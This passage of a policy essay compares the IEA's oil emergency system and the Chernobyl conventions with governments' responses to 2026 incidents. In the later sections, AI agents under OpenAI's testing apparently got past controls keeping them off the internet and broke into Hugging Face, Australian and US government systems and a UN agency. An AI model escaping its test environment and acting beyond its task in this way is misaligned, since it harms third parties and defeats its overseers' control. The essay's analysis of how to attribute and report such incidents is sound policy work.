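Stopping the measures required a large majority, but this rule protected a member only once the secretariat had formally found a shortage. Without such a finding, Sweden needed the support of other governments, which the founders had wanted to spare a member in trouble from having to seek.

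A year later Lantzke, the agency's executive director, wrote to members to explain which shortages counted. He included export cuts, wars and major natural disasters, but excluded strikes, ordinary market fluctuations and any shortage that was about to end. These exclusions are sensible, since nobody would want to redirect tankers across the world over a brief strike, but they also gave the secretariat more room to decide that a country with a shortage above 7 per cent did not qualify.

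### Persuasion in 1980, and what Keohane made of it

War between Iraq and Iran took about four million barrels a day off the market in the autumn of 1980. This time the IEA's members concentrated on limiting panic buying. They agreed to discourage companies from unusual purchases on the spot market, where buyers pay the price of the day, and to meet the gap from stocks. In December, with spot prices around $40, ministers also said companies could draw on the reserves the treaty required. When Turkey ran short, the agency looked for help for it, but oil reached Turkey by pipeline in January 1981, before it needed that help.

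By then the worst was over. The IEA history quotes a 1982 study by Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, who thought oil companies would probably have used up their stocks without being asked. Business was slack, their tanks were full and high interest rates made storage expensive. Badger and Belgrave still gave governments much credit for not bidding against one another and for showing they would let the reserves be used.

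In *International agencies and the art of the possible*, the American political scientist Robert Keohane (1982) built a more general argument on these two years. He observed that the IEA had negotiated informally, persuading governments and companies to restrain demand, spread shortages fairly and manage their stocks sensibly. It had not used its formal emergency powers or written new rules for governments. In his view, international organizations matter more for helping governments to agree than for making and enforcing rules, though he claimed only that they can increase co-operation "at the margin".

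Keohane's account fits 1980 better than 1979. The IEA talked to everyone in both years, but in 1979 its members agreed on a vague target while buyers kept filling their tanks. In 1980 stocks were already high and consumption was lower, so the agency was asking companies to do something that suited them.

Other people doubted that the sharing system would work at all. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, criticized errors in the data, misleading figures for emergency stocks and the lack of a proper way to settle price disputes. In a separate report, the GAO surveyed 15 American oil companies, and 12 of them wanted their government to be ready to step in if sharing placed an unfair burden on some companies. In 1981 the American energy specialist Alvin Alm pointed out that governments had been making special deals with individual producers, which raised doubts about whether they would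 share their oil in an emergency.

Gottlieb raises a broader objection in *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation*. He argues that the Western arrangements for oil depended on American power and collapsed when the United States lost its dominance in oil, and that later attempts to build a regime that could counter OPEC failed. He is right that the IEA did not break OPEC's hold on prices. But Keohane was asking whether the agency made co-operation somewhat easier, which it could do without countering OPEC.

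### From sharing oil to releasing it

IEA members concluded that a supply loss of less than 7 per cent could do serious damage. In December 1981 they agreed that the board must meet promptly after any significant disruption, whatever its size, and they listed the measures it could consider. In July 1984 they adopted a second decision, which made releasing oil stocks the main response.

The secretariat had said it preferred stocks because a release adds oil to the market immediately and can calm buyers even before the oil arrives. A release also costs little during the crisis, because governments have already paid for the oil.

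Under the treaty, other members must supply a country that is short of oil. In a stock release, governments put oil on the market or let their companies sell more of it, and refiners in the short country have to buy what they need. They may have to outbid buyers from countries that contributed nothing. But a stock release doesn't require anyone to calculate each country's share or order a company to divert a tanker.

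Changes in the oil trade made the market method more practical. Spot trading had grown perhaps twentyfold by the mid-1990s and made up most of the international oil trade, by the IEA history's estimate. A country that one producer refused to supply could usually buy from someone else. The main danger was now high prices for everyone, which the old allocation formula did not address.

However, the members gave up the automatic start, because releasing stocks needs a political decision each time. The 1984 decision partly made up for this by committing every member to contribute in some way.

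In February 1995 the board agreed that it would normally consider stocks and demand cuts before the sharing system, even when a loss passed 7 per cent. It did not amend the treaty, so the system remains legally available. The agency had rehearsed sharing in seven simulations between 1976 and 1992.

### The six releases

The volumes below are what members pledged, which is not always what buyers took.

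| Release | Cause | Volume pledged | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, about a fifth of it from demand cuts and other measures | calmed buyers, who took only part of the oil on offer |
| September 2005 | hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million barrels | hard to separate from the repair of American refineries |
| June 2011 | war in Libya | 60 million barrels | prices fell on the news but recovered within weeks |
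| March and April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | about 183 million barrels in two releases | the US Treasury estimated a modest fall in petrol prices |
| March 2026 | war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels | prices eased at first but stayed high for months |

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a United Nations embargo then removed 4.3 million barrels a day of Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil from the market. The IEA's board decided within a week that other producers could cover the loss. The average price of members' oil imports rose from $16 a barrel in July to about $34 in October, but the agency still did not act. Its officials explained that it responds to lost supplies, not high prices.

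That position was awkward because ministers had said in 1981 that they wanted to keep a disruption from sharply raising prices again. But there was a good argument for waiting, because a war might also have stopped Saudi exports, and the stocks would then have been far more valuable.

On 11 January 1991 the IEA's board adopted a plan that assigned each country a contribution, such as 1,125,000 barrels a day for the United States and 350,000 for Japan. France, Finland and Iceland took part although none was a member. The executive director, Helga Steeg, activated the plan on 17 January, the day the air campaign began, and the board ended it on 6 March.

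Buyers took only about half of the oil that the American and German reserves offered. A senior IEA official argued that the offer itself reassured the market. The agency's experts wrote more cautiously that the allies' early military success had "a decisive effect on markets", and also credited the plan with a significant calming effect. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because the two happened within hours of each other.

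Later estimates have the same problem. In 2022 the US Treasury estimated that releases by the United States and its partners had lowered American petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. The range is wide because it depends on what prices would have been without the releases, and the estimate also includes American oil sold outside the IEA's programme. Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026) compares the 183 million barrels released in 2022 with the much larger release that followed.

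### The release of 2026

War in the Middle East began on 28 February 2026 and soon closed most of the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed in 2025. Exports through the strait fell to less than a tenth of their earlier level, according to the IEA (2026). On 11 March, eleven days after the war began, all 32 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels. Japan had already said it would not wait for formal approval (Reuters, *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan*, 2026).

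The national contributions, which the IEA (2026) published later that month, totalled 426 million barrels. The United States promised 172 million and Japan 80 million, together about 60 per cent of the total. Canada and Mexico promised to pump about 28 million barrels more oil instead. Governments chose their own contributions and put the oil on the open market. The announcement did not mention supply rights or any member owing oil to another.

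Oil had neared $120 a barrel that week and then eased, partly because traders expected a release of emergency stocks, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to release record 400 million barrels of oil from stockpiles* (2026). But it still cost about $96 on 13 November, when the market was finally returning to surplus. IEA members had released 349 million barrels by early November and expected the total to reach about 420 million by the end of February 2027, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026).

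These quantities, though huge, are small next to what the world uses. Spread over the eight months from the decision, 349 million barrels come to about 1.5 million barrels a day. Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) reports the IEA's forecast that world demand would fall by 2.7 million barrels a day in 2026, partly because of high prices. People who drove less or closed factories probably did more to balance the market than the emergency stocks did. The release made the adjustment less painful and gave Gulf producers some time to find other ways of exporting.

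Governments were also tempted to use the stocks for other purposes. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes the system as "not a tool for price intervention". However, according to Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* (2026), the G7 countries agreed in October to release up to 100 million barrels, at a time when the Trump administration was pressing for lower fuel prices before the American midterm elections. JPMorgan analysts thought the release mostly sped up deliveries already promised in March. Diesel was also in short supply at the time, so politics doesn't fully explain the decision.

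Member governments will have to refill their reserves. They still held about 1.1 billion barrels in early October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). But Al Bayan reports that the American reserve, the largest in the world, had fallen by mid-October to its lowest level since 1982. If another disruption comes soon, IEA members will have less oil to release.

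A unanimous decision in eleven days is a considerable achievement compared with 1973, when the OECD's members could not agree to share anything. The decision supports Keohane's view that the agency makes agreement easier. One country supplied two-fifths of the oil, which also gives some support to Gottlieb's emphasis on power.

### What happened to the duty to warn

Russia, Ukraine and Japan all belong to the notification convention, but its wording hardly mattered at Fukushima in March 2011, the largest accident since Chernobyl. Japan told the IAEA on the day the tsunami struck that the plant had lost its outside power, and television then showed the explosions worldwide. Other governments complained more about slow and patchy information than about silence, and within a week the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo to ask for more.

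A smaller episode in April came closer to the problem the drafters had left unsolved. The plant's operator began to pour about 11,500 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea to make room for far more contaminated water. South Korea complained that nobody had told it beforehand. Japan's government answered that it had not broken international law, and it could argue that the release was too weak to matter for safety in another country.

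The clearest example is from 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature, between late September and early October. The IAEA asked governments in the region for their measurements and any known cause, but no country reported an accident that could explain it. In a 2019 study, Olivier Masson and a large group of European scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals and suggested that it came from Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. Russia denied that an accident had happened there.

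The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were far too small to harm anyone, so even if the scientists were right about Mayak, Russia might have had no duty to report the accident. A release can be detectable across a continent and still fall below the treaty's threshold for reporting, which the treaty never defined.

The argument has a weak point, however. The duty also covers releases that only *may* cross a border, so someone has to judge the risk in the first hours, before the wind has spread the material and anyone abroad has measured it. Staff at a plant that had just released a large amount of ruthenium could hardly have been sure that no neighbouring country was at risk. But only the state where the accident happened knows what its officials knew then, so other governments can't prove a breach without its help.

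The European Community chose a more usable test in 1987. Its members must notify one another when they take widespread measures to protect their own public in a radiological emergency. The Netherlands had proposed a very similar test in Vienna the year before. The Community's rule does not bind Russia, and it would not cover an accident if the government did nothing in response.

Informal reporting fills part of the gap. Since 2011 the IAEA has run a secure website where national contact points can post messages about incidents, including those the convention does not cover. A government can use it without conceding that it has endangered anyone, which makes it easier to report early. The scientists who traced the ruthenium belonged to a network of laboratories that had been comparing measurements informally since the 1980s. Such networks make a large release hard to hide, but they have no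 power to compel a government to explain it.

The war in Ukraine made it unclear who must report an accident at an occupied nuclear plant, a question the drafters had not foreseen. Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site on the first day of the invasion in February 2022 and the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in early March. The notification convention places the duty to report on the country that has the plant or controls it. At Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine could claim to be the country that has the plant and Russia was arguably the one that controlled it, so each could leave the duty to the other.

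In practice, Ukraine's regulator reported to the IAEA regularly, and the IAEA published summaries almost daily in the first months. From September 2022 the agency also kept experts at Zaporizhzhia, who could report whether the plant had lost power or come under fire while Ukraine and Russia blamed each other. The convention does not provide for a permanent team of observers, but in this case the team was probably more useful than any duty to notify.

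The assistance convention has been useful mainly in accidents outside power plants. In September 1987, a year after its adoption, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated, and the IAEA and several countries sent specialists. The drafters had chosen to cover any radiological emergency, which Moser thought too vague, but this scope allowed the treaty to be used for hospital and industrial accidents that cross no border.

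### How international organizations survive

The IEA was still acting in emergencies more than fifty years after its founding, which is not typical. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray found that about half of the international economic organizations she examined were still doing their work. Roughly a tenth were dead, and 38 per cent were what she called "zombies", whose staff still drew salaries and whose officials still met, but which made no real progress on what their members had founded them to do. The healthy organizations tended to have more independence and a better chance of attracting good staff, which is easier in an appealing location.

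Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 no longer existed. She later found that organizations were more likely to end if they were new, had few members or lacked a central structure. Outside shocks, such as wars, were a leading reason organizations ended.

Judged by these findings, the IEA's prospects in 1974 were mixed, since it was new and small but had a board with real powers and a host that could support it. It widened its mandate in 2015 to cover energy security beyond oil and in 2022 to include the minerals used in clean energy. Its members and associated countries now account for over 80 per cent of the world's energy use, up from 40 per cent in 2015.

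An organization can also work well while one of its main functions goes unused. The IEA is not a zombie, but the allocation system at the centre of its treaty has never allocated any oil. Gray's categories describe whole organizations, so they would not capture this. They would not fit the Chernobyl conventions either, which can fall out of use but can't die as an organization does, because the IAEA would exist without them.

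An international body can also close without having failed. COVAX closed when its work was done, as its founders had intended, but that would look the same as a collapse in a count of closures.

Neither Gray nor Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tested whether being created in a crisis affects how long an organization lasts. Such organizations could be shorter-lived, because hurried founders may give them narrow tasks and governments may lose interest once the danger passes. But a crisis may also bring in powerful members and real commitments that a slower negotiation would have weakened. The IEA fits this second argument fairly well, but one long-lived agency can't show how often such organizations survive.

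Someone could test this by matching every international body founded within, say, two years of a major shock with one of similar size in the same field that wasn't founded after a shock. The hard part would be finding the crisis-born bodies that were forgotten because they stopped after a few meetings.

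## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 meet the conditions

In July 2026 AI systems that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. It later emerged that OpenAI's systems had also entered or probed government websites in Australia and the United States and targeted a United Nations agency. In earlier disasters it mattered whether anyone could establish the cause and whether the harm crossed a border, and both are fairly easy to check here. The cause became clear within days, mainly because OpenAI admitted it. The harm crossed borders but was slight. By early December governments had agreed on a dialogue and a warning channel but had founded no new international body.

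### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was running security tests on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models were involved in the incident, but a research model that the company used only internally was mainly responsible. The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet.

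The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose agents were behind it. On 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and said so publicly the next day in a statement with Hugging Face (OpenAI 2026).

Nine days is quick for a case like this, and luck may have helped. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the order of events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found out that it was responsible for the break-in when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Before the two companies spoke, Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in and OpenAI knew that its agents had got out, but neither knew the whole story.

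After Chernobyl, Swedish technicians could detect the radiation with their own instruments, whether or not Moscow admitted to it. In this case, the company that had caused the harm held the decisive records. Hugging Face might have worked out the answer alone, but proving it would have been much harder if the company had denied everything.

OpenAI let outsiders check its account. It worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to confirm what the agents had done in OpenAI's own network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to assess the agents' behaviour. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the two organizations published a 91-page one.

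OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour behind the attack had formed in May. The outside review therefore left out most of the time in which someone at OpenAI might have noticed the problem and stopped it.

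OpenAI's admission is strong evidence of who carried out the attack, since a company has little reason to confess to one it did not commit. The admission is weaker evidence of how far the damage went or how early staff could have known, because the company has an interest in how those questions are answered.

The Hugging Face attack is not a strong case of harm across borders. Hugging Face has users all over the world, but it is an American company, and so is OpenAI. A foreign government could reasonably have treated the attack as an American problem, much as most governments treated Three Mile Island.

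### Harm in other countries

The Australian case was more clearly international. On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later.

Australia waited 84 days, about 28 times as long as other countries waited for the Soviet announcement after Chernobyl. The comparison is a little unfair because the 84 days are counted from the access itself, and OpenAI may not have known about it for much of that time, while the people at Chernobyl knew almost at once that their reactor had exploded. The Soviet government did not disclose the full extent of the damage until 25 August, according to The Option Space. That was 121 days after the accident, whereas OpenAI published its detailed report on the Hugging Face attack 46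 days after the attack began.

A late warning of an intrusion also does less harm than a late warning of nuclear fallout. But an organization that doesn't know about an intrusion can't fix the weakness or tell the people whose records may be affected. There may also be no equivalent of the alarms at the Forsmark plant. If a government's own systems fail to detect an intrusion, it depends on a foreign company to notice and report it.

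Another victim was UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), a UN body in Geneva. According to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N.* (2026), OpenAI told UNCTAD about activity that had targeted UNCTAD's system more than 16,000 times. This figure does not measure damage. UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting, which Hans Blix had also preferred to guidelines in 1986.

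Other companies besides OpenAI were involved. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta and Google also made disclosures. Companies supplied nearly all of this information, so we can't use it to tell how common such incidents are. A company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, and so will appear more dangerous.

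None of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone. *"Urgency Is Real"* (Common Dreams, September 2026), an article on experts who wanted stronger government action, quoted the view that "the harms have been limited" and that this was luck. That may well be right, but a foreign minister deciding whether to devote months to a treaty would so far be weighing incidents such as an unauthorized visit to a health portal, which are hard to compare with contaminated milk in a dozen countries.

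### Knowing what happened and agreeing who was at fault

Attribution covers both what caused an event and who is responsible for it, and one can be clear when the other isn't. By the end of August hardly anyone disputed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it was less clear whether to blame the model, the company that developed it, the people who ran the test or whoever gave the instructions.

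OpenAI's account supports more than one answer about what caused the breach. It describes the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks, meaning that the models did things nobody had asked for, which puts the cause in the models. But the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and it concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On that evidence, the fault lies largely with people.

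In September a UN-backed scientific panel offered a way to combine these explanations. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was capable of pursuing that goal, and operated in surroundings that allowed it to. He said all three conditions were met that summer in a real system outside the laboratory (Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026)). The company that trains a model is mostly responsible for the first two conditions, and whoever runs it is mostly responsible for the third.

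OpenAI had built the model, set up the test and written the instructions, so it had nobody else to blame. Most AI systems in ordinary use, however, involve several companies.

Suppose a French hospital uses an agent built on an American company's model to organize its records. An Indian contractor sets the agent up with more access than it needs, and it deletes test results at a laboratory in Belgium. The American company's records show what the model did, the contractor's show what access the agent had, and the hospital's show what it was told to do. With all three sets of records, investigators could probably reconstruct the accident in a week. The three parties could then argue for years over who should pay, each correctly pointing out that the accident would not have happened without the other two.

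Founders don't always have to settle that argument. Governments agreed on the 1986 notification convention without settling who should pay for Chernobyl. A body that only passes on warnings needs to know which system caused the harm and whether it is still running, while one that sets safety standards or awards damages needs to know much more about fault.

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) proposes, as a minimum, transparency requirements that ensure people can always trace an AI system's actions to a person, a company or a state. Such a rule would have shortened the search in July, but it would not have established whether OpenAI had been careless, which is harder to determine.

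The experts in the Common Dreams article wanted a new American federal agency to investigate such incidents. With the right legal powers, its investigators could examine a company's records without an invitation and choose which weeks to cover. This would fix the main weakness of the METR and Redwood review. But an American agency would not necessarily answer questions from officials in Canberra or Geneva.

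### What governments did, and how soon

Times in the table are counted both from the start of the attack on Hugging Face and from ten days later, when it became publicly known that the attack was an AI company's accident.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Days from the attack (11 July) | Days from OpenAI's admission (21 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel's brief on AI agents | 21 September | 72 | 62 |
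| Heads of AI companies address the UN Security Council | 23 September | 74 | 64 |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | 25 September | 76 | 66 |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | 80 | 70 |
| Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI | 19 November | 131 | 121 |

Australia also began an inquiry, which is the kind of national response that most earlier disasters produced.

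The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could publish its brief on agents quickly because the panel already existed. The brief was its first on a particular subject. The panel is probably the closest thing AI has to the expert side of the IAEA. But its members can only advise, and governments have not given it a secretariat to draft treaties or a conference to adopt them.

At the Security Council, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments to co-operate on safety standards. An Associated Press report, relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026), described them as pleading with the UN to regulate the technology they were designing. The United States had asked the Council to act after the attacks of September 2001, but it was not doing so this time.

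The White House accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Perhaps the best precedent is the institute that American nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island. The accord could develop in the same way if its auditors get as much access as the institute's inspectors had.

### The US-China channel

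The agreement between the United States and China is the most important response, because the two countries lead the world in AI. It began during the eighth round of their trade talks in September, when officials held a first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue.

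On 25 September, the last day of a state visit to Washington by China's president, Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House promised another exchange "by November", and China's State Council promised one "in November". The American text also uses "super intelligence", a term President Donald Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) uses the American name, while Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to AI. The difference is small so far, but officials will have to define an incident, and a shared term would help.

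The agreement came 76 days after the attack, about half the time the Chernobyl conventions took. The incident probably influenced what Trump and Xi agreed on more than when they agreed on it. They had already met in Beijing in May and would have had a summit in September whatever OpenAI's agents had done. But the agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, and a channel specifically for incidents looks like a response to that summer's events.

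Agreeing on a warning channel also doesn't make it operational. In mid-November Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly how serious an incident must be, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The notification convention was vague, but it at least specified what to report and to whom.

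Bessent confirmed on 10 November that preparations for the next round were under way, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which gave the round's date as the 27th. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly, hour-long meeting amid new disputes over American restrictions on AI chips.

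Xi called for China and the United States to work together to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* links the concern about unsupervised agents to the intrusions into Australian and American government sites. It also reports that officials were due to settle the details of the incident channel within days.

The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two governments did not put this in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An oral understanding may have some value between two leaders who get on well, but it gives their successors and generals very little guidance.

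On 24 November the China–US dialogue on AI was still due that month, according to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026). Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The following day the United States announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners, including 20 per cent on China (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). China asked the United States to return to dialogue and reserved the right to respond.

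It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. Bessent and He had apparently not held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

The trade talks were a convenient host for the dialogue because senior officials already met there regularly, so nobody had to create a new forum. But this arrangement also ties the safety dialogue to the tariff dispute. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the officials who are supposed to warn each other about runaway software may stop meeting. At the Paris conference of the 1970s, progress on oil similarly depended on the talks about debt and raw materials.

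### Proposals for a new body

People have discussed a more permanent body, but no government has pushed hard for one. In October a Russian newspaper asked Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, about an AI equivalent of the IAEA. He thought it unlikely because the spread of the technology is very hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)). Someone can copy a model in minutes, which makes models harder to track than uranium, a physical material that inspectors can weigh.

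Xi has asked the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI. He has also proposed a community for sharing open-source AI and a common cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The community and the platform are meant to give developing countries more access to AI, and would not investigate accidents or warn anyone about them.

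No government has taken the lead on AI as the United States did after the oil embargo. Governments adopted the Chernobyl conventions 153 days after the accident. The same period counted from 11 July ends on 11 December 2026, and as that date approached there was no sign of a comparable negotiation on AI.

### Three larger disasters

The incidents of 2026 did little damage, so they can't show how governments would respond to a serious one. Wilkinson and colleagues sketch several worse cases, using three categories from an international report on AI safety. An AI system may malfunction, for example causing infrastructure to fail; somebody may use one to do harm on purpose, as in a biological attack; or society may come to depend on AI in a way that makes many systems fail together, as in a financial collapse.

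The Option Space describes a scenario in which an AI system shuts down electricity grids in several countries for a week. The harm would be obvious and would cross borders within seconds. Engineers would have good records of which equipment failed and when, but those records would be split among several grid operators and the AI developer.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which AI did not cause, gives some idea of how long it takes to explain such a failure. The Spanish government published its explanation 50 days later. It found that voltage had risen out of control, and it criticized both the grid operator and the power companies, which then blamed each other. If a foreign company's model were involved, governments would also argue about access to its records. They could still agree fairly quickly on a duty to warn one another, since grid operators in neighbouring countries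 would need to know at once whether the same model was running in their own control rooms.

A biological attack would be much harder to trace. Investigators would first need to know whether somebody had released the disease deliberately, and governments still can't agree on the origin of Covid-19. They would then have to find the person responsible before they could ask whether AI had helped. If the attacker had used a commercial chatbot, the company might have a record of the conversations, but a freely available model run on a private computer might leave no record anywhere else.

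Finding out who caused an incident could take years. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI did not close the case until 2010. It blamed a government scientist who had died before he could stand trial, and a panel of experts later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI had full access to the laboratories concerned, which foreign investigators might not get.

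The harm, on the other hand, would be enormous and might fall on every major power. Governments would certainly want to act, but they would probably see the event as a disease outbreak and a crime, with AI as one of the tools. They might strengthen WHO or tighten the rules on who can buy dangerous biological materials, and leave rules on AI models for later.

Investigators of a financial collapse would have excellent records, because exchanges log every trade to a fraction of a second, but the records would still be hard to interpret. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by hundreds of points within minutes and then mostly recovered. Regulators published a joint report 147 days later that attributed much of the crash to one large automated sale. Five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged a trader based near London with contributing to it. If many banks used similar models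 that all sold at once, each model might have worked as designed, and there might be nobody to blame.

Governments are more likely to act within weeks in this case than in the other two, because central banks can lend money overnight, the Financial Stability Board already exists, and the United States and China would both be losing money. But they would be acting on banks. For example, financial regulators might write and enforce a new rule limiting how many banks can rely on the same AI supplier.

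In each case governments would have good reason to turn first to the organization that already deals with that kind of damage. A large AI disaster might therefore lead to a quick international response but not to a new body for AI. This would be less likely if one model caused several kinds of damage at once. Wilkinson and colleagues expect AI crises to spread this way, for example from a cyberattack to a market panic. No single existing organization could then claim responsibility for the whole problem, though the cause would also be harder to trace.

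### Too little harm, or too much rivalry

The response may have been modest because the harm was modest. Governments held briefings, opened inquiries and agreed to warn each other, which was roughly what the incidents called for. Voters did not press them for a treaty over a health portal in Australia. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that he expects fatal AI mistakes to happen repeatedly, "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". On this view, the policy window has hardly opened yet. Chesterman similarly argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. His examples are the two world wars and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which suggest that the crisis would have to be very severe.

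The other explanation is that rivalry between the United States and China would block a serious response, however large the harm. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through an international agreement, and that China can't accept inspections of confidential training methods and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

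Both governments have since given them some support. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. In Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, responded to calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for a slower pace by saying that "development is paramount".

The strongest evidence for the second explanation is Covid-19, which killed millions of people worldwide but still led to a weak treaty that the United States has not joined. The strongest evidence against it is the response to Chernobyl. The Cold War was a deeper rivalry than the present one, yet both sides signed the notification convention on the day it opened, because it required them only to give warnings. An AI incident channel requires about as little, since it needs no inspectors and nobody has to reveal how a model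 works. The speakers in Hong Kong who rejected a slowdown still thought the two countries could co-operate on such a channel. One of them, Gong Ke, said the countries should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

In 1986 the Soviet Union was under heavy pressure from neighbours whose fields the Chernobyl accident had contaminated, and a narrow treaty let it look responsible while giving up little. The known incidents of 2026, however, began with American companies, and the foreign victims were an ally and a UN agency with no power over the United States. The US government could therefore respond with a voluntary domestic accord.

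The small harm from the 2026 incidents is enough to explain why no government has tried to found a body for AI. Rivalry better explains why such a body, if founded, would be unable to inspect models or limit their development. The incident channel will provide some further evidence, because it requires little of either government and both have already accepted it. If they can't agree on which incidents to report and who should answer the phone, the size of the next disaster may matter less than Liao and Chesterman expect.

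## What would have to be ready for an AI body to be founded in months

Governments finished the Chernobyl treaties in five months partly because they already had the IAEA and expert guidelines to work from. To reach an AI agreement as quickly after a disaster, they would need a host, a draft text, someone able to establish what happened, and a decision about which countries to invite. They could prepare all of this in advance, but so far they have made real progress only on possible hosts.

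### A host

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes that test AI models. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name around the time of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its co-ordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

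The Network's strength is its technical staff. Its institutes test models together, and some have agreements with the leading AI companies that give them unusual access. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore consider the Network the most viable home for expert teams that would respond to an incident across borders. But the Network cannot adopt a treaty, and its members work for their own governments. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that the US institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. Any government body might do the same, but other countries may not accept its staff as neutral investigators.

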